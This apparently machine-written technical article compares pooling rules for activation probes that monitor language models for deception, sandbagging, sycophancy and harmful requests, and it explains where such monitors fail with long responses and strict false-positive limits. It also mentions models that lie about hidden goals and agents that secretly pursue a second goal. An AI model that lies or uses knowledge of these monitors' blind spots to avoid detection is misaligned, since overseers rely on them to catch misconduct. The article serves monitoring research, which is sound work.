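# Pooling Strategies for Response-Level Probes That Detect Misaligned Model Behavior

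## What a response-level probe is and where pooling enters

A response-level probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and gives a whole response one score, such as how likely it is to contain a deliberate lie. AI developers and safety researchers build such probes as monitors partly to save money. Using a second language model to check every conversation can double the bill (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*), whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Activations may also carry information that the written text does not show.

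A model produces one activation vector per token, or roughly one per word, and a response may have twenty tokens or twenty thousand. Any response-level probe therefore needs a pooling rule, a function that turns any number of token vectors or token scores into one vector or score. The simplest rule takes the average, and another keeps only the highest value. Which rule works depends on how much of the response contains the evidence, and on whether the probe is used on responses like those it was trained on.

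### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and turns each one into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama-3.3-70B, a model that many probing studies use. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions, and the model predicts the next token from the output of the last layer. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It can reflect only the text up to that token, so only activations at or after the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence.

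A linear probe assigns to an activation x the score

s = w·x + b,

where w is a vector of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. Training starts from examples with known labels: y = 1 for the behaviour of interest, y = 0 for its absence. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability, and the logistic loss

−[y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))]

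is small when the probability agrees with the label and large when the probe is confidently wrong. An optimiser adjusts w and b to lower the total loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (σ(s) − y)x, so each step moves w towards the activations of positive examples that score too low and away from the activations of negative examples that score too high. The language model itself does not change. In the end w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Some probes put a small neural network in place of w·x, which lets them learn curved boundaries.

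### The model's conduct and the user's intent

Some probes monitor whether the model itself is deceiving someone or sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use the term "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, which excludes mistakes.

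Other probes are meant to detect harm that begins with the user. Kramár and colleagues built theirs to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the user's input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also score the model's replies, but to stop people from extracting instructions for weapons. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose a broader target, situations in which a model error could do serious harm.

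Much of the best evidence on pooling comes from monitors of this second kind, and it may not carry over to deception. A person can usually label a harmful request by reading it, but whether a response is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two specially trained models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though the denial is true for one and a lie for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe on the activations separated the two sets almost perfectly. Here no word of the response marks the lie, so it is much less obvious which tokens a pooling rule should favour.

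### Why the labels cover whole responses

If every token had a label marking it as deceptive or honest, a probe could learn from tokens directly, and pooling would matter only when the monitor combines the token scores. Such labels are rare. Cunningham and colleagues have one label per exchange between user and model, but they want a prediction at every token so that they can interrupt a harmful reply. *Safe responses matter*, a 2026 study of guardrails for models that handle images as well as text, defines harmfulness for the output as a whole, so even in principle the status of a single token is ambiguous. Deception has the same difficulty. Suppose a model knowingly gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge. The false token is the year, but the model may have settled on the lie several words earlier, and the activations there may show it more clearly.

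Labels can be finer than one per conversation, but they take more work to produce. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a language model to divide long conversations into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation. The model then labelled each chunk by working through a fixed series of policy questions, and a chunk stayed unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts. Chunk labels let a monitor distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it, which a single label for the conversation cannot do. A chunk still contains many tokens, so their scores must still be pooled, though over a shorter span. In their main comparison, Alfano and colleagues score each chunk by its highest token score.

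### From activations to an alarm

Pooling is one of several choices in building a monitor. The builder first picks a layer. Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues compared candidate layers on training data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

The next step is to choose the scored span, the set of tokens that the probe will pool. Tokens outside the span get a weight of zero before any pooling rule applies. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) choose the span to suit each behaviour. Their deception examples come in pairs with the same assistant statement, preceded by an instruction to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. If the span included the instruction, the probe could learn to detect only the word "deceptive", so they score just the statement, which is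 seven of the 56 tokens in the pair that they print. For sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false belief, they score only the reply. For high-stakes situations, they score all the content of the conversation but drop the formatting markers between turns, which are the same in every example. These markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the pooled signal.

The probe then scores the tokens, the pooling rule combines the scores, and the monitor raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold requires judging how bad false alarms are relative to missed detections. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

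Scoring and pooling can also come in the opposite order: the rule combines the vectors first and the probe scores the result. For a linear probe with mean pooling, which gives every token in the span the same weight, the order makes no difference. With n tokens,

(1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ + b) = w·[(1/n) Σ xᵢ] + b.

The average of the token scores (left side) equals the score of the average vector (right side). A researcher can therefore train on one averaged vector per response and later apply the same w to single tokens to show where in the text the score rises.

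The identity depends on the score being linear. If a probe outputs max(0, x) for a single number x, a common operation in neural networks, and two tokens have the values −1 and +1, the average of the scores is 0.5, but the score of the average is 0. Converting scores to probabilities before averaging also breaks the identity. Four tokens with scores 4, 0, 0 and 0 have an average score of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, but the average of their probabilities is 0.62.

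The order of pooling and scoring also matters when pooling takes a maximum. Suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and w = (1, 1). Each token scores 1, so the highest score is 1. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives the vector (1, 1), which belongs to neither token and scores 2. Pooling first can be an advantage because it can combine evidence from different tokens, which a rule that scores tokens separately and keeps the highest score cannot do. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) look for factual errors in model answers by passing each token through a small network, taking the maximum of each resulting feature over the response, and scoring the combined vector. One feature can therefore come from the start of an answer and another from the end.

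### One bad token, or the text as a whole

Multiple instance learning means training on labels for groups of items when the items themselves are unlabelled. The groups are called bags and the items are called instances. Here the response is the bag and its tokens are the instances. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, gives the standard assumption that a positive bag contains at least one positive instance and a negative bag contains none. In symbols, Y = max yᵢ, where Y is the bag's label and the yᵢ are the unknown labels of its instances, each 1 or 0.

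Hollinsworth and colleagues use a definition of this form, with statements in place of tokens. A transcript counts as positive if its final response asserts at least one thing that the model believes to be false, no matter how many true statements accompany it. Under the standard assumption, the maximum is the natural pooling rule, since one clear instance is enough to make the whole response positive.

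Taking the maximum token score also makes harmless responses easy to misclassify. Carbonneau and colleagues note that a classifier that mislabels just 1% of the instances in each negative bag gets every negative bag wrong. In a monitor, the false-positive rate grows with response length. Suppose a probe falsely flags one harmless token in 10,000, independently for each token. With the maximum, it flags about 10% of harmless responses of 1,000 tokens and 63% of those of 10,000 tokens.

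Many properties do not fit the standard assumption. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of detecting a traffic jam in a photograph, where each car is a positive instance but one car does not make a jam. They use the term collective assumption for cases like this, where the label depends on several instances together. McKenzie and colleagues found that their high-stakes label was of this type, since it often depended on the context of the whole conversation. In their tests, the rules that use every token did best overall. The maximum did comparatively well on only one dataset, of medical dialogues, where specific words may have decided the label. *Safe responses matter* uses an assumption between these two, treating an output as harmful when enough of its instances show harmful signs. Deception could fall anywhere in this range, from a false figure in an otherwise accurate report, which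 fits the standard assumption, to an answer that misleads by its emphasis throughout, which fits the collective one.

### Measuring a monitor

Researchers usually summarize a probe's quality with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. AUROC requires no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing probes whose scores have different scales.

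A monitor in use needs a threshold and scores far more harmless responses than bad ones, so the true positive rate at 1% false positives is a more informative figure. This is the share of bad responses that score above a threshold that only 1% of harmless responses exceed. Even this standard is lenient when the behaviour is rare. Among 100,000 responses with 100 lies, a 1% false positive rate produces 999 false alarms, or about twenty for every correct alarm if the monitor catches half the lies.

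A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly as an alarm. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that gave about twelve false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe for whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Its AUROC was 0.92 over single attempts. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The sample is small, and Gao labels it insufficient.

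The acceptable false positive rate depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that rates of 20 to 40% could be acceptable if an alarm only sends the case to a checker that uses more compute. By contrast, the complete system of Cunningham and colleagues, which uses a probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Research on lie detection often reports only AUROC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) does so deliberately because it studies how models represent lies, and it acknowledges that a deployed detector would need a strict limit on false positives.

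### How length changes the result: a worked example

A small calculation shows why the choice of pooling rule matters. Suppose a response contains one lie, which spans ten consecutive tokens. Token scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 3 for tokens in the lie and 0 for harmless tokens.

Under mean pooling, the lie raises the average of n tokens by 10 × 3/n = 30/n. The random noise in that average has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The ratio of this shift to the noise is therefore 30/√n, which falls as the response grows because the lie's share of the text shrinks faster than the noise.

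Max pooling keeps the highest token score. The highest of the lie's ten scores is about 4.5 on average, regardless of the response's length. The highest harmless score rises slowly, on average, as the number of harmless tokens grows, so it is more likely to exceed the lie's highest score in a longer response. A third rule, window pooling, averages each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. The window that covers the lie averages 3. Harmless windows stay well below that because averaging ten scores reduces the noise to 0.32.

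| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: shift divided by noise | 3 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Mean: lies caught at 1% false positives | 75% | 8% | 2% |
| Maximum: expected harmless peak (lie: 4.5) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Maximum: lies caught at 1% false positives | 93% | 67% | 34% |
| Ten-token window: expected harmless peak (lie: 3) | about 0.7 | about 1.0 | about 1.2 |
| Ten-token window: lies caught at 1% false positives | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

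These figures assume a separate threshold for each length. A monitor that uses one threshold for all lengths does worse. With the threshold that gives 1% false positives at 100 tokens, the maximum would raise a false alarm on 63% of harmless 10,000-token responses. The mean would raise no false alarms at that length, but it would also catch no lies. A fixed threshold of 2 works at all three lengths for the ten-token window.

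Mean pooling has failed in a similar way in practice, in a monitor of user requests. Kramár and colleagues used short prompts to set the threshold for a mean-pooled linear probe. The probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts.

The window works well here because its width is assumed to match the length of the lie. With windows of 100 tokens, the lie would add only 0.3 to a window's average, and the highest average among harmless windows in a 10,000-token response would be about 0.32. The ranking reverses when the evidence is spread across the response. If every score in a deceptive response of 10,000 tokens were raised by 0.1, the mean would be ten standard deviations above that of a harmless response, while the expected maximum would rise only from 3.9 to 4.0.

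Independence between tokens is the least realistic assumption here. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how similar activations are at different distances along a text in five open models, and found correlations that generally grow stronger in deeper layers. In an extreme case, each block of ten neighbouring tokens shares the same random noise and the lie fills one block. A response of 10,000 tokens then has only 1,000 independent scores, so the mean's shift divided by noise falls from 0.3 to about 0.1. The lie's ten tokens share one noise value, so their expected peak is 3 instead of 4.5, below the harmless peak of about 3.2. The window does no better than the maximum, because averaging ten copies of the same noise doesn't reduce it.

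Real scores should lie somewhere between the two cases. Cagnetta and Acevedo also found that the correlation levels off at long distances instead of falling to zero, and they attribute the remainder to a component shared by the whole text. Averaging over more tokens of the same response cannot remove such a component. However, they compared entire activation vectors, while a probe's score depends on a single direction, where the correlation may be weaker or stronger. The correlation along that direction has to be measured from the probe's own scores on harmless responses.

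## Averaging all tokens or reading a single one

The simplest way to avoid averaging is to use one activation and ignore the rest. A probe with last-token readout scores only the final token of the scored span,

s = w·xₙ + b,

whereas mean pooling gives each of the n tokens a weight of 1/n. Neither rule has parameters of its own, so the probe's weights are all there is to train.

### Why the last token can represent the whole text

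In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's activation, so only the last token has had access to the entire text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores sentences for environmental, social and governance content, therefore treats the last activation as a summary of everything before it. Last-token readout did better than the mean and the maximum on the environmental task, which was the easiest, but the maximum did best on the other two.

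Speech researchers have tried both reading a single output and averaging all of them for speaker verification, which means checking whether two recordings come from the same person. *Exploring a Unified Attention-Based Pooling Framework for Speaker Verification* (2018) describes an early design that used a recurrent network, which reads a recording frame by frame and updates an internal memory. The design kept only the output at the last frame, on the belief that it encoded the whole sequence. Average pooling later became the most popular method, although it implicitly treats every frame as equally important. *Phonetic-attention scoring for deep speaker features in speaker verification* (2018) describes a drawback of averaging. The score for two recordings is the dot product of their average vectors, which equals the average dot product over all pairs of frames, including pairs in which the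 speakers are making different sounds.

### Why it often falls short

Training optimises a language model's last activation for predicting the next token, and it summarises the text well only as a by-product, if at all. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues more generally that pooling across positions can recover information that no single position retains, because each activation holds a compressed and filtered version of its context.

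Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, put limits on how strongly each input token can affect the two readouts. Let A be a matrix in which A_{j,i} describes how much of input token i reaches position j through all the layers. Each row sums to 1, and A_{j,i} is zero when i comes after j. If K is a constant that depends on the model's depth, the sensitivity to token i is at most

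K·A_{n,i} for the last token, and (K/n)·Σⱼ A_{j,i} for the mean.

The last-token limit depends on a single entry of the matrix, which can become very small in a deep model. The limit for the mean adds up every route from token i to any later position. Summed over all input tokens, both limits equal K, so the rules differ only in how they distribute that total. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and every position weights itself and all earlier positions equally. Last-token readout then gives each input token 1% of the total. The mean gives the first token about 5% and the last token 0.01%, because the first token influences all 100 activations and the last token only one. These are upper limits, so they don't measure how much information gets through.

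The gap can be very large. Ding and colleagues used both kinds of vector to search for documents, with three models and seven datasets, and the mean beat the last token in all 21 combinations. With Mistral-7B on a dataset of scientific claims, the mean scored 42.1 out of 100 and the last token 0.35. In a separate test of sentence similarity, last-token vectors got sharply worse as the input grew longer. However, these tests compare raw vectors with each other. A trained probe can learn to ignore the parts of the last activation that only concern the next word, so the last token's disadvantage should be smaller there.

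Last-token readout also depends on which token comes last. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use, and reads it at the final token after adding each model's chat formatting. In five of six models, the separation was best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it appeared in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so the study also reports that model's average score over all prompt tokens.

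One remedy is to add text that makes the last token informative. After each step of an agent's work, Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and a prewritten answer, "No." Their simplest probes read the final token of that answer, so they read the same kind of token however long the transcript is. The researchers then repeat the procedure with "Yes." and use the difference between the two scores, which cancels any part of the score that comes from the context alone.

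On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a second goal, these single-token probes mostly came within 0.05 AUROC of probes that read every token of the added question and answer, at least on the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear single-token probe reached 0.89 and the two many-token probes reached 0.98. A small neural network that read the same single token reached 0.94, so part of that gap comes from the linear probe's simplicity.

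### When averaging adds information

Averaging seems to help more with text the model generated than with the prompt. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images and asked it to imagine each scene. They then tested whether captions of images that a vision model judged similar also had similar activations. The average over 128 generated tokens matched the vision model's judgments better than any single generated token did. The average over the prompt matched them much less well (0.184, against 0.410 for the generated text) and was no better than the best single tokens near the prompt's end. Early prompt tokens can dilute the average because they come before most of the caption.

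Averaging also reduces noise, which alone might have produced the gain. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the averaged vectors. The original average matched the images better than the noisy versions did, but this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the image-caption pairs. They conclude that different tokens hold complementary information about the scene.

The benefit of averaging more tokens depended on which model wrote the text. When Qwen3 processed text by a weaker model, OLMo3-7B, adding tokens to the average first improved the match with images and then reduced it. Wang and colleagues suspect that later tokens included claims that conflicted with facts Qwen3 had learned, such as OLMo3's claim that a Dublin power station is in Ontario. This could matter for deception probes, because researchers often train them on responses that the probed model did not write.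 But the match with images measures what a text is about, and a deception probe needs more specific information than that.

Averaging all tokens and reading only the last one perform almost equally well for trained probes on ordinary prose. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. The average AUROC was 0.770 for the mean and 0.764 for the last token. The last token scored higher than the mean on Llama-3.1-8B (0.777 against 0.767) and lower on the other two models.

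These averages combine very different results. Six of the properties were so easy that nearly any rule exceeded 0.90. Four others averaged between 0.39 and 0.41, which Agarwal describes as near chance, but with hundreds of passages per property, a value that far below 0.5 suggests that the probes systematically reversed the labels. The harmless passages in these datasets are rewrites of the positive ones. If the cross-validation put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe could score the test passage like its near-copy, which has the opposite label. The choice of rule mattered more for the six properties of medium difficulty, where the best rule overall, a hierarchical form of window pooling, beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

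Agarwal also chose each model's layer by how well the mean performed there, which may put the last token at a disadvantage. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), the last token generally did better in deeper layers, reaching an AUROC of about 0.8, and the mean offered no advantage with trained probes. The study's explanation is that averaging makes context available early, while the last token needs more layers to accumulate it. The choice of layer can therefore favour one method when the two are compared at a single layer.

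### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio provide the most direct comparison of the two rules on a model's own misconduct. They trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and fitted the direction w in two ways. The first, difference of means, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

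The second, logistic regression, finds w by minimising the logistic loss. Combining each method with last-token readout and with mean pooling gives four probes. A fifth probe uses attention pooling, a weighted average with learned weights, and is trained only with the logistic loss.

All five did well on held-out examples from the training datasets, with AUROCs between 0.885 and 1.000. The harder tests used new datasets. The deception datasets were AI Liar, with 54 examples, and Roleplaying, with 742. The high-stakes test used 2,984 real conversations between people and an assistant. The sycophancy test kept the format of the training data but changed the subject to arithmetic. The table gives the AUROC on the new datasets.

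| Probe | Deception, both sets | AI Liar | Roleplaying | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.679 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.722 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
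| Logistic regression, attention | 0.685 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the best rule depends on where in the text the two classes differ. Whether a situation is high-stakes depends on the whole text, and the three probes that use every token performed best on that task. The sycophancy replies follow a template. In one pair, the user is a professor who believes that Bishkek is in Germany, and the two replies are identical until they name either Germany or Kyrgyzstan. The last token comes just after that word and reflects it, whereas the mean gives most of its weight to the shared opening. The attention probe can learn which tokens to weight, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the word that echoed the user's claim.

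The pattern is less clear for deception. Mean pooling beats the last token by 0.15 with logistic regression, but the last token is slightly ahead with difference of means, and the confidence intervals overlap. The advantage of averaging therefore depends on how the direction is fitted.

The training data may explain part of this. Bajwa and Poesio cut off each training statement five words before its end, so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. A last-token probe therefore learns from a word in the middle of a sentence, such as the final "as" in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". In the new datasets the answers are complete, so the probe reads the end of a finished answer. This change affects mean pooling less because the last token is only one of many that it averages. The logistic last-token probe fell from 0.996 on held-out training data to 0.818 on AI Liar and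 0.554 on Roleplaying. The change of token can't fully explain the drop, since the difference-of-means probe reads the same position and its scores fell less.

The two deception datasets also differ in how their honest and deceptive examples are built. In AI Liar, the two versions share the same answer and differ only in the instructions before it. For example, a seller's assurance that a T-shirt contains no cotton is true under one set of instructions and false under the other. The training data has the same structure, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar. In Roleplaying, the answers differ. A student who missed a deadline, for instance, either admits to poor planning or invents a grandmother's surgery. No probe exceeded 0.71 on this dataset. The change of dataset therefore affected scores far more than the choice between averaging and reading the last token.

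None of these probes would be usable as an alarm by itself. At a 1% false positive rate, the best one detected 7.5% of the deceptive responses in the combined set. For high-stakes conversations, the logistic probes detected 5.1% with the mean and 5.5% with the last token, so the mean's clear advantage in AUROC disappears at a strict threshold. For sycophancy, the difference-of-means probe detected 20% with the last token and 1.8% with the mean.

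Bajwa and Poesio attribute their low scores partly to their model's size, since a logistic probe from Apollo Research reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. They also acknowledge that the sycophancy result reflects templated replies. A sycophantic reply in free prose might flatter the user in its first sentence, and the last token would then have no advantage.

Another limitation is that the sycophancy probes may partly detect agreement of any kind. A reply that echoes a false claim looks just like one that echoes a true claim. Replies that echo true claims count as candid and make up 29% of the negative training examples, but Bajwa and Poesio did not measure how well the probes separate them from sycophantic replies. A probe that detected echoes perfectly but could not distinguish true claims from false ones would rank a sycophantic reply above 71% of the candid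 ones and tie with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic set has a similar share of true claims, such a probe would get about the scores in the table. The best probes reached 0.976 on held-out training data, so they must have detected more than agreement there.

They also chose each layer by how well a mean-pooled probe performed there. For deception, this was layer 12 of 32, which is fairly early. If last-token probes need a later layer, as the study of rhetorical questions suggests, the choice of layer may explain some of their worse performance.

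### When two texts differ only at the end

In one common design, mean pooling gives exactly the same information as the last token, but on a scale that changes with length. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested probes in 15 models for whether a claim is true. For each claim, they built two prompts containing the claim and the question "Is this claim true?", one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe's input is the difference between the two prompts' activations.

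Suppose each prompt has L tokens. Since no activation reflects later text, the first L − 1 activations are identical in the two prompts. They cancel when one average is subtracted from the other:

(1/L)(h₁ + … + h_{L−1} + h_yes) − (1/L)(h₁ + … + h_{L−1} + h_no) = (h_yes − h_no)/L.

Gorbett and colleagues confirmed this on 5,030 short factual claims. The mean-pooled and last-token differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99999), and the ratio of their vector lengths matched the number of tokens.

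Dividing by L changes the threshold a probe needs. Suppose the last-token difference along the probe's direction is 6 for true claims and 2 for false ones, so a threshold of 4 separates them. Both values can be positive because "Yes" and "No" are different words and produce a constant difference whatever the claim. Gorbett and colleagues found that this constant part was typically 1.7 times as large as the variation between claims. The next table shows these values after mean pooling at two lengths, which are close to the medians of the shortest and longest datasets in their study.

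| | Last token | Mean, 20 tokens | Mean, 195 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | 6 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| False claim | 2 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0.20 | 0.021 |

A mean-pooled probe trained on the short claims has a threshold of 0.20 and would classify every long claim as false, while one trained on the long claims would classify every short claim as true. Resetting the threshold on the new dataset can correct for a difference in typical length, but not for a mixture of lengths. A false claim in a 10-token prompt scores 2/10 = 0.20 and a true one in a 60-token prompt scores 6/60 = 0.10, so the false claim scores higher and no single threshold can classify both correctly.

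Averaging reduced measured performance less than in this example. Switching from the mean to the last token raised the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by 0.022 and did not change the AUROC of logistic probes. The gain was largest on a dataset with long claims, and there was none on the dataset with the shortest claims. The switch also reduced the share of false claims that the probes of two different models both accepted, from 11.0% to 9.1% with difference of means and from 12.2% to 8.8% with logistic regression. The study's main conclusions were the same with either pooling method.

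### Where the evidence has to be

The same cancellation explains when averaging helps in other matched pairs. Take two responses of n tokens that follow the same context and are identical until token k, and let Δⱼ be the difference between their activations at position j. The difference between their averages is

(1/n)(Δₖ + Δₖ₊₁ + … + Δₙ).

If two responses first differ at the last token, as with "Yes" and "No", only that token contributes to the difference between their averages. The sycophancy replies come close to this case. If the instructions before the response differ, as in AI Liar, every token can contribute, and the difference between the averages need not shrink as the response gets longer.

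Mean pooling assumes that the evidence affects a fairly constant share of the scored span. Last-token readout assumes that the model carries the evidence forward to the final position, and that the final token plays the same role in use as it did in training. A false sentence in the middle of a long, otherwise honest report can violate the assumptions of both methods, depending on how long later activations reflect the lie. Researchers can measure this by comparing token scores, position by position, in pairs of responses that differ only in that sentence.

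## Statistics pooling: adding the spread to the mean

Mean pooling discards information about how much the activations vary from token to token. Two responses can have the same average even if one stays near it and the other swings between extremes. Statistics pooling keeps some of this information by appending the standard deviation of the token vectors to their mean. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from speaker recognition.

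### One vector per speaker

Speaker recognition means identifying people from their voices. *Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (Bai and Zhang, 2020) distinguishes speaker verification, where a system accepts two recordings as a match if their similarity score exceeds a threshold, from speaker identification, where it picks the speaker from a list. Recordings can have any length and contain any words, so the system has to turn each one into a fixed-size vector that reflects the voice more than the words.

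Frames, which are short slices of sound, play the role of tokens here. A new frame typically starts every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of speech contain about 3,000. For several years the leading method was the i-vector, which fits a statistical model to the sounds in a recording and compresses the result to a few hundred numbers. *X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018) instead trained a neural network to tell speakers apart and used it to map each recording to a vector, called an x-vector.

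An x-vector network has three parts. The first turns each frame and its neighbours into a feature vector. The second pools these vectors over the recording, and the third compresses the result. During training, a final layer predicts the speaker from the compressed vector. Verification uses only the compressed vector, because the speakers are usually not in the training data.

Let the n frames have feature vectors x₁ to xₙ. Statistics pooling computes

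μ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and σ = √[(1/n) Σ xᵢ² − μ²],

where the squares and the root apply to each coordinate separately. The pooled vector is [μ; σ], with twice as many numbers as one frame's vector.

Okabe, Koshinaka and Shinoda (2018), in *Attentive Statistics Pooling for Deep Speaker Embedding*, let some frames count more than others. A small network gives each frame an importance score eᵢ = v·f(Wxᵢ + b), where f is a nonlinear function and v, W and b are learned. Exponentials turn the scores into weights that sum to 1:

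αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ).

The same weights enter both statistics:

μ̃ = Σ αᵢxᵢ and σ̃ = √[Σ αᵢxᵢ² − μ̃²].

Suppose one coordinate has the values 1, 1 and 4 in three frames. With equal weights, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is √(6 − 4) ≈ 1.41. With weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is √(8.5 − 6.25) = 1.5.

### How much the spread helped

Earlier x-vector work used the standard deviation without reporting how much it contributed. Okabe and colleagues measured this by training the same network with four pooling layers: the mean, the attention-weighted mean, the mean with the standard deviation, and the attention-weighted mean with the attention-weighted standard deviation.

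They used two tests. The first was part of a 2012 evaluation by the US standards institute NIST and used telephone recordings of about 30, 100 or 300 seconds. The second was VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from online videos, with 40 test speakers and recordings of about eight seconds. The table gives equal error rates in percent. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts different speakers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects the same speaker, so lower is better.

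| Pooling | NIST, all | 30 s | 100 s | 300 s | VoxCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.57 | 3.58 | 2.07 | 1.86 | 4.70 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 1.99 | 3.00 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 4.52 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 1.58 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 0.82 | 4.19 |
| Attention-weighted mean and standard deviation | 1.47 | 2.46 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 3.85 |
| i-vector, for comparison | 1.50 | 2.66 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 5.39 |

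Adding the standard deviation to the mean reduced errors more than adding attention did. On the NIST test, the standard deviation cut the plain mean's error rate by 39%, and attention cut it by 23%. On VoxCeleb, the reductions were 11% and 4%. Using attention together with the standard deviation cut the error rate by a further 7% on NIST and 8% on VoxCeleb.

The advantage of the spread was also more consistent under a stricter measure. Okabe and colleagues calculated a detection cost assuming that only one comparison in 1,000 involves the same speaker, which is similar to the odds in monitoring for rare misconduct. At those odds, false acceptances dominate the cost. On VoxCeleb, attention alone raised it from 0.550 to 0.598, while adding the standard deviation lowered it to 0.530.

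The spread helped more in longer recordings, reducing the error rate by 30% at 30 seconds, 40% at 100 seconds and 56% at 300 seconds. Okabe and colleagues say it helps because it captures variation over long stretches of speech. Each of their feature vectors draws on only 15 frames, or about 0.15 seconds, whereas the standard deviation is computed over the whole recording. The older i-vector still did best at 300 seconds, so the network was losing some information about the speaker. The study gives one figure per system and no error bars, so the smallest differences, such as 2.49 against 2.46, mean little.

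### Standard deviations alone, and correlations

Pooling both the mean and the standard deviation doubles the number of inputs, which could itself explain the improvement over the mean alone. *Revisiting the Statistics Pooling Layer in Deep Speaker Embedding Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) controlled for this by pooling only the standard deviation, which has as many inputs as the mean. Replacing the mean with the standard deviation lowered the error rate on VoxCeleb from 3.36% to 2.41% with an x-vector network and from 2.35% to 1.56% with a ResNet, a deeper network. In both networks, the standard deviation alone also did better than the two statistics together, so the information in the spread must account for much of the gain.

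Wang and colleagues also tried skewness, which measures whether values lean to one side of the mean, and kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. Both did worse than the plain mean.

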